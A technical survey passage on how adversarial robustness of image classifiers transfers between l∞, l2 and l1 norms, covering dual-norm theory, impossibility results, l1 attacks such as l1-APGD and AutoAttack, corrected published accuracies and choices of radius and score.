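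The scores also qualify the case for l2 training, because it reduces clean accuracy. The l∞-trained network at radius 4/255 and the l2-trained network at radius 2.4 have about the same clean accuracy, but the l∞-trained one scores higher in both norms. l2 training has the advantage at larger radii. At radius 4.7, its clean accuracy is 82.3% and its l2 score is 82.0, a score l∞ training did not reach at any radius.

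## Why robustness in l∞ and l1 can conflict: theory, 2016 to 2020

Threshold filters explain why l∞ training failed against attacks in other norms on MNIST, but not the milder conflict on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh found no gradient masking. A more general cause appears even in linear classifiers, which resist l∞ attacks better when they put their weight on a few inputs and l1 attacks better when they spread it evenly over many.

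### Linear classifiers and dual norms

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an input with true label y, the margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the answer is right. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the attacker looks for the δ that lowers the margin most within the budget. The largest change that a perturbation of size 1 can cause is the dual norm of w:

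$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

An l∞ attacker can move every coordinate by the full budget, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the l1 norm of w. An l1 attacker does best by putting the whole budget into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the l∞ norm of w. The l2 norm is its own dual.

A perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the dual norm. Leaving aside the limits of the pixel range, the classifier therefore withstands every attack of radius ε if m is greater than ε‖w‖∗. Dividing the margin by the dual norm gives the radius it tolerates in each norm:

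$$r_\infty = \frac{m}{\|w\|_1}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad r_1 = \frac{m}{\|w\|_\infty}$$

Take two classifiers in 100 dimensions, and an input on which both have a margin of 1:

| Weights | r∞ | r2 | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A hundred weights of 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The two classifiers are equally robust in l2. Spreading the weight over all 100 coordinates makes the classifier ten times more robust in l1, because no single coordinate matters much, but ten times less robust in l∞, because the attacker can add up a hundred small changes.

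The trade-off holds for any weights. The sum of the squared weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, and so

$$r_\infty \, r_1 \le r_2^2$$

For a fixed level of l2 robustness, a linear classifier can gain l∞ robustness only up to a point before it loses l1 robustness. The same bound implies that a classifier that is robust in both l∞ and l1 must also be robust in l2.

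Dual norms govern training as well as attacks. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which penalises every training example whose margin is below 1. They let an adversary add noise to the examples, with a limit c on the total size of the noise. When no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimising the worst-case loss turns out to be the same problem as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the dual norm:

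$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big]_+ \;=\; \min_{w,b}\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big]_+$$

[z]₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The examples share one noise budget, whereas adversarial training gives each image its own, but the dual norm appears in both cases.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, work that first appeared in 2016, applied this to deliberate attacks. Preparing for l∞ noise means penalising the l1 norm of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero. Preparing for l1 noise means penalising the largest weight, which tends to make all the weights equal in size. They measured how even the weights are with

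$$E = \frac{\|w\|_1}{d\,\|w\|_\infty} = \frac{r_1}{d\, r_\infty}$$

which runs from 1/d for a single non-zero weight to 1 for weights of equal size. (The second expression restates their measure in terms of the radii above.)

Demontis and colleagues tested a spam filter based on 200 words and a detector of malicious PDF files based on counts of 114 keywords. In both, a realistic attacker changes as few features as possible, which is an l1 attack. The classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the attacker changed more features. They also tried l2 attacks, on handwritten digits, but no l∞ attacks, so their experiments support only one side of the conflict, that evenly spread weights help against l1 attacks.

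### A data set on which no classifier resists both

A more flexible classifier might escape a trade-off that binds linear ones. Tramèr and Boneh proved that on some data no classifier of any kind can. They used an artificial distribution, introduced earlier by Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0 \end{cases}, \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}$$

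where α is a constant. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists every l∞ attack with a radius below 1, because no such attack can change the feature's sign, but an l1 attack with a budget slightly above 1 defeats it. If a classifier instead sums the weak features, an l1 attacker has to move the sum by about 200 to change a typical answer, but an l∞ attacker can make the whole set look like the other class by shifting each weak feature by 0.04.

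Their Theorem 1 sets the radii at ε∞ = 2η and ε1 = 2. Every classifier's error, averaged over the l∞ and l1 attacks, is then at least one half, which is the error of a classifier that always answers +1.

The proof needs only one attack in each norm. The l∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the other class and leaves the strong feature alone. The l1 attacker flips the strong feature, a change of 2 in l1 norm, and leaves the weak features alone. A +1 example after the l∞ attack then has the same distribution as a −1 example after the l1 attack, with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. Predicting +1 is correct for the first example and wrong for the second, and predicting −1 does the reverse. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1, and stronger attacks can only lower them.

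An l2 attacker who shifts all the weak features by 2η needs a perturbation of length 2η√d = 2α, or 4 in the example, however many features there are. The l∞ size of the same shift is 2η, which falls towards zero as d grows. Tramèr and Boneh extended the result to other pairs of dual norms, but l2 is its own dual, so it forms no such pair.

The theorem shows that the data alone can cause a conflict, but photographs may not have the same structure. Tramèr and Boneh say that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and suggest only that networks may learn superficial statistics with similar properties. Images are probably less extreme. At the usual radii, people still recognise the pictures after either kind of attack, so some way of classifying them withstands both. The theorem is also sensitive to the radii. With ε∞ = 1.5η and ε1 = 3, Tramèr and Boneh constructed a non-linear classifier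 whose error against both attacks is at most 35%.

The conflict was mild in the CIFAR-10 networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on both norms. It appeared only on new images, since the networks classified all the training images correctly. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they failed to find features robust in both norms.

### l∞ against l2

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied l∞ and l2 instead. In their example, the two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii R1 < R2. For each norm, they considered the boundary of points equally far from both spheres in that norm. In l2, this boundary is the sphere halfway between them.

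The l∞ boundary is quite different. To find a point on it, place a small cube on top of the inner sphere, with one face touching the north pole, and enlarge it until its corners reach the outer sphere. In high dimensions the corners of a cube are far from its centre, √d times as far as its faces, so they reach the outer sphere while the cube is still small. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres in l∞. When d is large, its straight-line distance from the pole is close to

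$$\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{R_2^2 - R_1^2}{d}}$$

For fixed radii, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With radii of 1 and 3 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, Δ is about 0.05, whereas the halfway sphere is 1 away from both classes everywhere. An l2 attacker who starts at the pole therefore needs about a twentieth of the budget needed to reach the halfway sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks on such spheres with a provable l∞ defence, and the networks became less robust to l2 attacks as the dimension grew. Like Tramèr and Boneh, they rejected the claim that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had overfitted to l∞.

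Their example does not support their further conclusion that no single boundary can be optimally robust in every norm. Moving a point from either class to the halfway sphere requires a perturbation with an l2 norm of at least 1, and therefore an l∞ norm of at least 1/√d. No boundary can guarantee more than that in l∞, because the two spheres are only 2/√d apart in that norm along the diagonal. The halfway sphere is therefore optimal in both norms by their own measure, the distance from the boundary to the nearest data point. On this data, a boundary that is optimal in l∞ may be fragile in l2, but it doesn't have to be.

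A second argument compares the volumes of the l∞ and l2 balls. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, chose radii that give the two balls equal volume (ε∞ = 0.031 and ε2 = 0.83 on CIFAR-10). They proved that the fraction of volume the balls share goes to zero as the dimension grows. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, give a corrected formula, which puts this fraction below about 10⁻¹³ on CIFAR-10. Their table still lists 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which does not follow from the formula. They inferred that a defence covering the whole l∞ ball is unlikely to help much against l2 attacks.

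Adversarial examples are not spread evenly through the l2 ball, so Araujo and colleagues checked where they fall, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 before and after l∞ training. With the l2 version of PGD, which uses its full budget of 0.83, none of the perturbed images lay inside the l∞ ball before or after training. But the attack made fewer, larger changes after training. The largest change to a single colour value rose on average from 0.075 to 0.200, or from about 19 to 51 steps on the 0–255 colour scale.

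Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest l2 perturbation that causes a misclassification, so its results are a better guide to where the decision boundary is. The share of its adversarial examples that lay inside the l∞ ball fell from 70% before l∞ training to 29% afterwards. The training had removed many of the nearby errors inside the ball, and the attack found others outside it.

Araujo and colleagues took this to mean that the l2 robustness of an l∞-trained network is "almost null". Their own accuracy figures contradict them:

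| Training | Clean | l∞ PGD, 0.031 | l2 PGD, 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| l∞ | 85% | 43% | 37% |
| l2 | 85% | 37% | 52% |

At a radius well above the usual 0.5, l∞ training achieved about 70% of the l2 robustness of l2 training. The attack was a plain 20-step PGD, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower, but nothing suggests they are near zero. The location of the adversarial examples relative to the l∞ ball shows which ones l∞ training is certain to remove, but not how much farther away the remaining ones are, and that distance determines l2 robustness.

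### Robustness in both extremes covers the norms between them

In their 2019 paper on provable robustness, Croce and Hein derived how much l2 robustness a classifier gains from being robust in both l∞ and l1. They gave two answers, depending on what is known about the classifier.

If nothing else is known, the classifier is safe only inside the union of the two balls. The shortest perturbation that leaves both balls changes one coordinate by ε∞ and spreads the rest of the l1 budget evenly over all the others. Its length is the radius of the largest l2 ball that fits inside the union:

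$$\epsilon_2^{\text{union}} = \sqrt{\epsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

For CIFAR-10, with ε∞ = 8/255 and ε1 = 12, the largest l2 ball contained in the union of the l∞ and l1 balls has radius 0.218. This is less than half the usual l2 radius of 0.5. The l1 ball alone contains an l2 ball of radius 12/√3072 ≈ 0.217, so the l∞ robustness adds almost nothing.

For an affine classifier (a linear one with a constant term) the result is much better. Such a classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If both balls lie on the same side of it, then so does every weighted average of a point in one ball and a point in the other. The set of all these averages is the convex hull of the two balls. It fills in the gaps between the spikes of the l1 ball and the faces of the l∞ cube, and the largest l2 ball inside it has radius

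$$\epsilon_2^{\text{hull}} = \frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - a + a^2}}$$

where a is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 382.5, so a = 0.5 and the radius is 12/√382.25 ≈ 0.614. Croce and Hein print 0.6178 in their later fine-tuning paper, but their formula gives 0.6138. Apart from the small correction for a, the radius is √(ε1ε∞), the same value that the inequality for linear classifiers gives. It does not depend on the dimension, and it is nearly three times the radius for the union. On ImageNet, radii of 4/255 and 255 give almost exactly 2, the l2 radius that Croce and Hein used there. With an l1 radius of 75 it would be only about 1.08.

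A deep network with ReLU units divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output is an affine function of the input. The hull argument therefore holds as long as both balls around an image fit inside one region. Croce and Hein trained small networks with a penalty that pushes the borders of the regions, as well as the decision boundary, away from the training images. On CIFAR-10, at ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.1 and ε1 = 2, they proved that 35.4% of the test images were safe in all three norms. None of the other training methods they compared gave a provable figure above 2%. But these radii are a quarter or less of the usual ones, and the network's clean accuracy was only 53%.

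At the usual radii, the balls around an image cross many regions, so the hull bound is only a rule of thumb. Tramèr and Boneh give a counterexample in which a classifier can be robust in both balls but not in their convex hull. The classifier with at most 35% error uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits what an l1 attacker can gain by changing it further. Now suppose an attacker combines the norms, using two thirds of the l∞ budget and one third of the l1 budget. The l∞ part moves the mean of every weak feature to zero, and the l1 part sets the strong feature to zero. Nothing in the input then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than chance.

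Real networks seem to behave more like affine classifiers than this example does. When Tramèr and Boneh used such mixtures to attack their CIFAR-10 network trained on both norms, its accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 61.1% when the attacker had to choose one norm for each image. Croce and Hein tested the l2 prediction more directly. They briefly fine-tuned an l∞-trained network on both norms, using several pairs of l∞ and l1 radii, from 4/255 and 24 to 16/255 and 6. The hull radius is the same for all these pairs, while the union radius ranges from 0.44 down to 0.13. The resulting networks had similar l2 robustness, as predicted from the hull radius. Croce and Hein's training method E-AT, which is based on this result, uses no l2 attacks.

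### Consequences for l∞-trained models

A model trained only in l∞ has one of the two guarantees that the hull bound needs. How much robustness it has in l2 and l1 depends on how its weights are distributed, which l∞ training does little to control. The linear case again makes this concrete. Take a classifier whose weights are scaled so that it tolerates exactly 8/255 in l∞, and compare two sets of weights:

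| Weights | r∞ | r2 | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 equal weights | 8/255 | 0.63 | 12.5 |
| The same, plus one weight 20 times as large | 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The even weights meet the usual radii in all three norms. Adding one large weight lowers the l2 radius by about a quarter but cuts the l1 radius to a nineteenth. In l2 the large weight counts as much as the other 400 combined, and in l1 it alone determines the radius. An l∞ attacker gains as much from one weight of 20 as from 20 weights of 1, so training against that attacker does not discourage the large weight. Under l∞ training, l2 robustness should therefore survive some unevenness, but l1 robustness should collapse as soon as a few pixels have a strong influence.

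Training on l∞ adversarial examples is also unlikely to expose a network to the kind of perturbation that an l1 attacker uses. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks in both norms, at the small radii of their provable-robustness experiments. On all four data sets, they found no l1 adversarial examples inside the l∞ ball and no l∞ adversarial examples inside the l1 ball.

The inclusions between the balls point the same way. If a model were perfectly robust at the usual CIFAR-10 radius in one norm, it would be certain to withstand attacks up to the following shares of the usual radii in the others:

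| Robust in | Share of ε∞ = 8/255 | Share of ε2 = 0.5 | Share of ε1 = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 8/255 | 100% | 6% | 0.3% |
| l2, 0.5 | 29% | 100% | 4% |
| l1, 12 | 12% | 43% | 100% |

Robustness in l∞ guarantees the least in the other norms, and least of all in l1. Robustness in l1 guarantees considerably more in l∞ than l∞ robustness does in l1, which fits the asymmetry Tramèr and Boneh measured on CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein trained the same network separately in each norm at these radii, the robust accuracies in every column followed the order the table suggests. The table does not predict the sizes of those accuracies, however. The l∞-trained network kept 6.3% accuracy in l1 and 59.7% in l2, although the geometry guarantees only 6% of the radius in l2.

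## How transfer is measured: stronger l1 attacks, radii and scores, 2019 to 2026

Accuracies of 59.7% in l2 and 6.3% in l1 are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Researchers have had a strong attack for l∞ and l2, PGD, since 2017, but they had nothing as dependable for l1 until 2021. Some l1 accuracies published before then for l∞-trained networks were far too high, one by 52 percentage points.

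### Why l1 is hard to attack

In l1, the PGD step that raises the loss fastest moves a single coordinate:

$$s_1(g) = \mathrm{sign}(g_j)\, e_j, \qquad j = \arg\max_i |g_i|$$

where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so an attack that moves one value at a time needs at least 12 steps to spend a budget of 12, and more if its first choices were poor. Attacks used in training usually have about ten steps.

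Tramèr and Boneh's attack SLIDE instead picks the t values with the largest gradients and moves each by the same amount:

$$s(g,t)_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_i)/t & \text{if } |g_i| \text{ is among the } t \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default t is 1% of all values, or 31 on a CIFAR-10 image. Croce and Hein tried five different shares on twelve networks. These are the accuracies of one of them, an l∞-trained ResNet-50 released by Engstrom and colleagues, after 100 steps at ε1 = 12:

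| Share of values moved per step | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under SLIDE | 34.0% | 23.6% | 14.2% | 17.0% | 59.4% |

With a poor choice of share, this network looks about as robust in l1 as a network trained for l1 robustness. The default was the best of the five shares for eight of the twelve networks, but 3% was better for three others, all of them trained on l1 attacks. A fixed share therefore doesn't test every kind of training equally hard, which is a problem when comparing them.

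### The pixel range and l1-APGD

The one-coordinate step is also flawed because it would put the whole budget of 12 into one value and take that value far outside the pixel range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein worked out the steepest step for the part of the l1 ball that lies inside the range. The attacker ranks the values by the size of their gradients, then pushes each in turn to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. This gives the figure of about 2ε1 changed values. It also partly justifies Tramèr and Boneh's earlier choice to move many values at once, which they made for speed.

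Earlier l1 attacks projected the perturbation onto the l1 ball and then clipped the image to the pixel range, which can leave part of the perturbation budget unused. Suppose the budget is 0.6 and an attack step would raise two values, now at 0.9 and 0.2, by 0.6 each. Projection onto the ball reduces each change to 0.3. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because the value cannot exceed 1, so the changes total only 0.4. The exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the pixel range gives changes of 0.1 and 0.5, which use the whole budget.

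In general, let v be the change before projection and γ_i the room that value i has left in the direction of the change. The exact projection makes the size of each change

$$|\delta_i| = \max\big\{0,\ \min\{|v_i| - \lambda,\ \gamma_i\}\big\}$$

and, if the change is over budget, picks λ so that these sizes add up to ε1. The older method picks λ before it takes the limits γ_i into account. Sorting the values gives the exact answer at about the same cost. In simulations, the older method left the perturbation far inside the ball when steps changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do. An attack that uses it can't easily reach large parts of the threat model.

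Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adjusts the number of input values it changes per step. It starts with 20% of them, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. After every 4% of its steps, it counts the changed values in the best perturbation so far and sets the number to two thirds of that count. If the number has stopped shrinking, the attack also reduces its step size. Otherwise it returns to the full step size, ε1, and restarts from the best perturbation. The attack therefore explores widely at first and later refines a few pixels. By the end, it changes around 2ε1 values per step on average, close to the theoretical figure, although the method does not enforce this.

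The strongest perturbations tend to lie on the edges of the l1 ball, which an attack takes many steps to reach from inside. The full version of l1-APGD therefore spends 30% of its steps in a ball of radius 3ε1 and 30% in one of radius 2ε1, projecting the result onto the next smaller ball after each stage, before it searches the ball of radius ε1. With 100 steps, it lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 in the table to 8.0%, compared with 14.2% for SLIDE. On the two networks for which Croce and Hein plotted progress by step, even the simpler version without the larger balls was more effective in 25 steps than the older PGD attacks were in 100.

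### AutoAttack and the revised l1 figures

Croce and Hein had put together AutoAttack in 2020 for l∞ and l2, and they used the new attack to add an l1 version. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four of the attacks in the set:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
- APGD with a targeted loss, which compares the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class. The loss divides this difference by the spread of the leading scores, so a network can't weaken the attack by scaling its outputs.
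- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within the radius.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but not its gradients.

In the l1 version, each form of APGD gets five runs of 100 steps and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, which makes it useful for testing networks such as the second one below (by Xiao and colleagues), whose gradients are known to mislead gradient-based attacks.

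| Attack, ε1 = 12 | l∞-trained ResNet-50 | Network with misleading gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 6.1% | 32.2% |
| APGD, targeted | 6.7% | 33.4% |
| FAB | 13.0% | 78.6% |
| Square Attack | 28.0% | 20.2% |
| All four | 4.9% | 16.9% |

To check AutoAttack, Croce and Hein combined five other l1 attacks, including SLIDE, the elastic-net attack and the Pointwise Attack, and took the worst result for each image. The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was lower than with this combination on most of the twelve networks, and never more than 0.7 points higher.

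For five of the networks, the original papers had reported l1 accuracies:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | l1, as reported | l1, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, first method | l∞, l2 and l1 | 84.6% | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, second method | l∞, l2 and l1 | 82.1% | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Madaan and colleagues | l∞, l2 and l1 | 82.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Xu and Yang | l∞ | 83.8% | 59.6% | 7.6% |
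| Kim and colleagues | l∞ | 81.9% | 81.2% | 15.1% |

The corrections are modest for networks trained on all three norms but very large for the two l∞-trained networks, which are the ones relevant to transfer. If the reported figures had been right, l∞ training would have given at least as much l1 robustness as l1 training. Kim and colleagues could not share their network, so Croce and Hein retrained it from the published code. They did not quite reproduce its clean accuracy, but that can't account for a difference of 66 points. The claims would not hold at a smaller test radius either, since the two networks kept only 21.0% and 30.1% at ε1 = 8.

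Training with the better attack, l1-APGD, also provided a baseline for judging how much l1 robustness l∞ training gives. Earlier l1 training on CIFAR-10 had mostly failed at this radius, and Maini and colleagues had ended up with less than 8% accuracy at ε1 = 12. When Croce and Hein trained on ten-step SLIDE, accuracy under l1-APGD suddenly dropped to almost zero after about 4,000 iterations, while accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. They suspect that the network had adapted to perturbations that all changed a similar number of pixels. When they trained on ten steps of l1-APGD instead, the collapse did not occur and the network kept 60.3% accuracy under AutoAttack.

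### Transfer between the three norms, remeasured

The 59.7% and 6.3% come from the fine-tuning paper of Croce and Hein, who trained PreAct ResNet-18, a small residual network, separately in each norm on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. The figures are averages over three training runs, tested with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack:

| Trained on | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Average | Union |
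|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |

The l∞-trained network's accuracy under l2 attack is 87% of the l2-trained network's, but its accuracy under l1 attack is only 11% of the l1-trained network's. It scores higher under l2 attack than under l∞ attack only because the l2 radius used is easier to defend against, and the l2-trained network scores nine points higher still under l2 attack.

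Nearly five of those nine points come from the difference in clean accuracy (84.0% against 88.9%). The rest comes from the attack, which lowers the l∞-trained network's accuracy by 24.3 points and the l2-trained network's by 20.2. The corners of the l∞ ball lie more than three times as far out as the l2 radius, so l∞ training covers long, evenly spread perturbations that the l2 test never uses, and this probably lowers clean accuracy. l∞ training also leaves out short perturbations that change some values by more than 8/255, which the l2 test allows, and this may explain the larger drop under attack.

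Training on l1 transfers to l2 better than training on l∞ does (64.9% against 59.7%). It transfers less well to l∞, but its 22.1% there is still 46% of what l∞ training achieves. The asymmetry between l∞ and l1 that Tramèr and Boneh found in 2019 at smaller radii therefore also holds at the standard radii and under stronger attacks. The same experiment with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network, gave similar results. The l∞-trained version kept 52.0% in l∞, 59.7% in l2 and 9.1% in l1.

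### How the radius changes the verdict

Stronger attacks did not settle how much robustness transfers, because the answer also depends on the radius. Croce and Hein ran the l1 version of AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 networks at two radii:

| Network | ε1 = 8 | ε1 = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, l∞-trained | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| ResNet-50, l2-trained | 44.2% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-18, l1-trained | 70.6% | 60.3% |

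When the radius grows by half, the l∞-trained network loses 11 points of accuracy and the l1-trained network loses 10. The l∞-trained network started much lower, so its accuracy falls from 23% of the l1-trained network's to 8%. At the smaller radius it keeps 16.0%, almost the same as the 16.4% that Tramèr and Boneh's l∞-trained network kept at ε1 ≈ 7.8. The networks differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that the drop from 16.4% to today's 5% or so is due more to the larger radius than to better attacks.

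The effect is much larger on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues tested two l∞-trained transformers at ε1 = 75: an XCiT-S trained by Debenedetti and colleagues and a ViT-S trained by Bai and colleagues. Croce and Hein had tested an XCiT-S and a DeiT-S (the same design as ViT-S) from the same two groups at ε1 = 255. Both studies used the same radii in the other norms, 4/255 for l∞ and 2 for l2.

| Network and l1 radius | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
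|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S, 75 | 72.3% | 41.8% | 46.2% | 22.7% |
| XCiT-S, 255 | 72.8% | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| ViT-S, 75 | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| DeiT-S, 255 | 66.4% | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |

The two papers almost certainly tested the same two networks. The clean, l∞ and l2 accuracies agree to within 1.3 points, and the small differences are consistent with the different test images and attacks. Singh and colleagues ran all of AutoAttack on 5,000 images, while Croce and Hein ran only the two APGD attacks. Croce and Hein's l1 accuracies are 19 to 20 points lower, which their weaker attack can't explain, but they also used a larger l1 radius. Read alone, Singh and colleagues' results suggest that half of these transformers' l2 robustness transfers to l1, while Croce and Hein's suggest that almost none does.

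A large radius can also hide differences between networks. At ε1 = 75, l∞-trained ResNet-50s keep about 4% and the transformers 22%, but at 255 they keep 0% and 3%. The advantage of l2 training is visible over a wider range of radii. Of two ResNet-50s from Engstrom and colleagues, the l2-trained one kept 40.5% at ε1 = 60 and the l∞-trained one 4.4%. At 255, they kept 14.0% and 0.0%.

### Image size and the choice of an ImageNet radius

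One way to judge these radii is to compare them with the CIFAR-10 ones, allowing for image size. Suppose somebody enlarges an image to twice its height and width, together with the perturbation on it. The l∞ size of the perturbation stays the same, the l2 size doubles, because there are four times as many values, and the l1 size quadruples. ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels have sides seven times as long as CIFAR-10 pictures, so the equivalent radii are 7 times as large in l2 and 49 times as large in l1:

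| Norm | CIFAR-10 radius | Enlarged to 224 by 224 | ImageNet radius in use | Share of the enlarged radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 50% |
| l2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 57% |
| l1 | 12 | 588 | 255 | 43% |
| l1 | 12 | 588 | 75 | 13% |

By this measure, a radius of 255 is about as strict as the customary ImageNet radii in the other norms, and a radius of 75 is much more lenient. The transformers' 22% at 75 is therefore not comparable with CIFAR-10 results at ε1 = 12. The argument is limited because it treats a one-pixel speck on a small picture as equal to a seven-by-seven block on a large one, and l1 attacks on large pictures don't have to use blocks. But neither paper gives a perceptual reason for its radius. Croce and Hein's reason for choosing 255 is geometric, since it matches their l2 radius through the hull formula.

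Resolution can vary even for a single network, because ImageNet classifiers resize pictures before processing them. Singh and colleagues tested eight l∞-trained networks at several image sizes, though the networks had been trained only on 224 by 224 images. An l∞ attacker with a fixed radius becomes more powerful at higher resolution because there are more values to change, yet all eight networks were most robust at 256 or 288. The gains in l∞ accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 2.2 points. The largest network's accuracy rose from 56.1% at 224 to 57.3% at 256. When the radius was doubled to 8/255, that network gained only 0.6 points at 256 and did worse at 288 than at 224.

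If the l2 radius stays at 2 while the image grows, the attacker can change each pixel less on average, which makes the transfer test easier. Singh and colleagues therefore also raised the l2 radius in proportion to the side length, and the gain in l2 accuracy became marginal. For l1, keeping the average change per pixel constant would mean raising the radius in proportion to the number of pixels, from 75 for images 224 pixels wide to 98 for images 256 pixels wide. An l1 or l2 robustness score on ImageNet therefore needs a stated resolution as well as a radius.

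### Average, union and relative scores

Papers on transfer often summarise robustness across several norms in one number, either the average of the robust accuracies or the union accuracy. The two can disagree sharply because a model can have a high average and still have almost no robustness in one norm. In the table for PreAct ResNet-18, the l∞-trained and l2-trained networks have similar averages, 38.0% and 40.5%, but the union accuracy of the l2-trained network is more than three times that of the l∞-trained network.

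Union accuracy can hide robustness in all but the weakest norm, because it can be no higher than the accuracy in that norm. For the l∞-trained network, it equals the l1 accuracy and so doesn't reflect robustness in the other norms. The l1-trained network is more than twice as robust in l1 as the l2-trained one, but its union accuracy is only slightly higher (22.1% against 20.9%). With the larger WideResNet, l2 training gives slightly higher union accuracy than l1 training (31.3% against 30.7%). Which norm is weakest depends on the radii, so a paper that tests at a small l1 radius can report high union accuracy without any gain in robustness.

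Calculating the union requires the results for each image. The l2-trained network keeps 27.3% accuracy against l∞ attacks and 25.3% against l1 attacks, but only 20.9% in the union, because some images survive one attack but not the other. The union also doesn't cover an attacker who splits the budget between norms, as in Tramèr and Boneh's mixed attacks.

Relative scores make hard and easy attacks comparable. Kang and colleagues' unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) is one such score, and the 87% and 11% calculated above for l∞ training are the same kind of ratio at a single radius. UAR has the drawback of giving extra weight to weak attacks, and all relative scores require a well-trained specialist for each attack. If the specialist is poor, as l1-trained networks on CIFAR-10 were before 2021, other models look better than they are.

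Two later benchmarks widened the range of attacks. A revised version of Kang and colleagues' paper introduced ImageNet-UA, which has eighteen new attacks that can't be described by a norm ball. It tests how well models handle unfamiliar attacks, so a good score is not evidence of l1 or l2 robustness. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) includes norm-bounded attacks along with spatial distortions and colour changes, covering nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. It compares a model with the best performance achieved on each attack, both on average and in the worst case. The average again hides weak spots and depends on which attacks are included. In the worst case, all 16 defended models tested did worse than random guessing, so that score does little to distinguish them.

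### Curves from minimum-norm attacks

A curve of accuracy against radius avoids the choice of a single radius. Drawing one with AutoAttack means running it again for every point. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model err on each image. If d(x) is the smallest size found for image x, with d(x) = 0 for images already misclassified, one set of runs gives the accuracy at every radius:

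$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of such attacks. One member is a new version of APGD that shrinks the radius for an image after each success and enlarges it after each failure. In l1, it keeps the exact projection and the adaptive number of pixels. They measured compute in passes through the network and built each ensemble greedily, always giving more passes to the attack with the largest expected improvement per pass. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust models and checked them on 13 others. Of these 30 models, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each.

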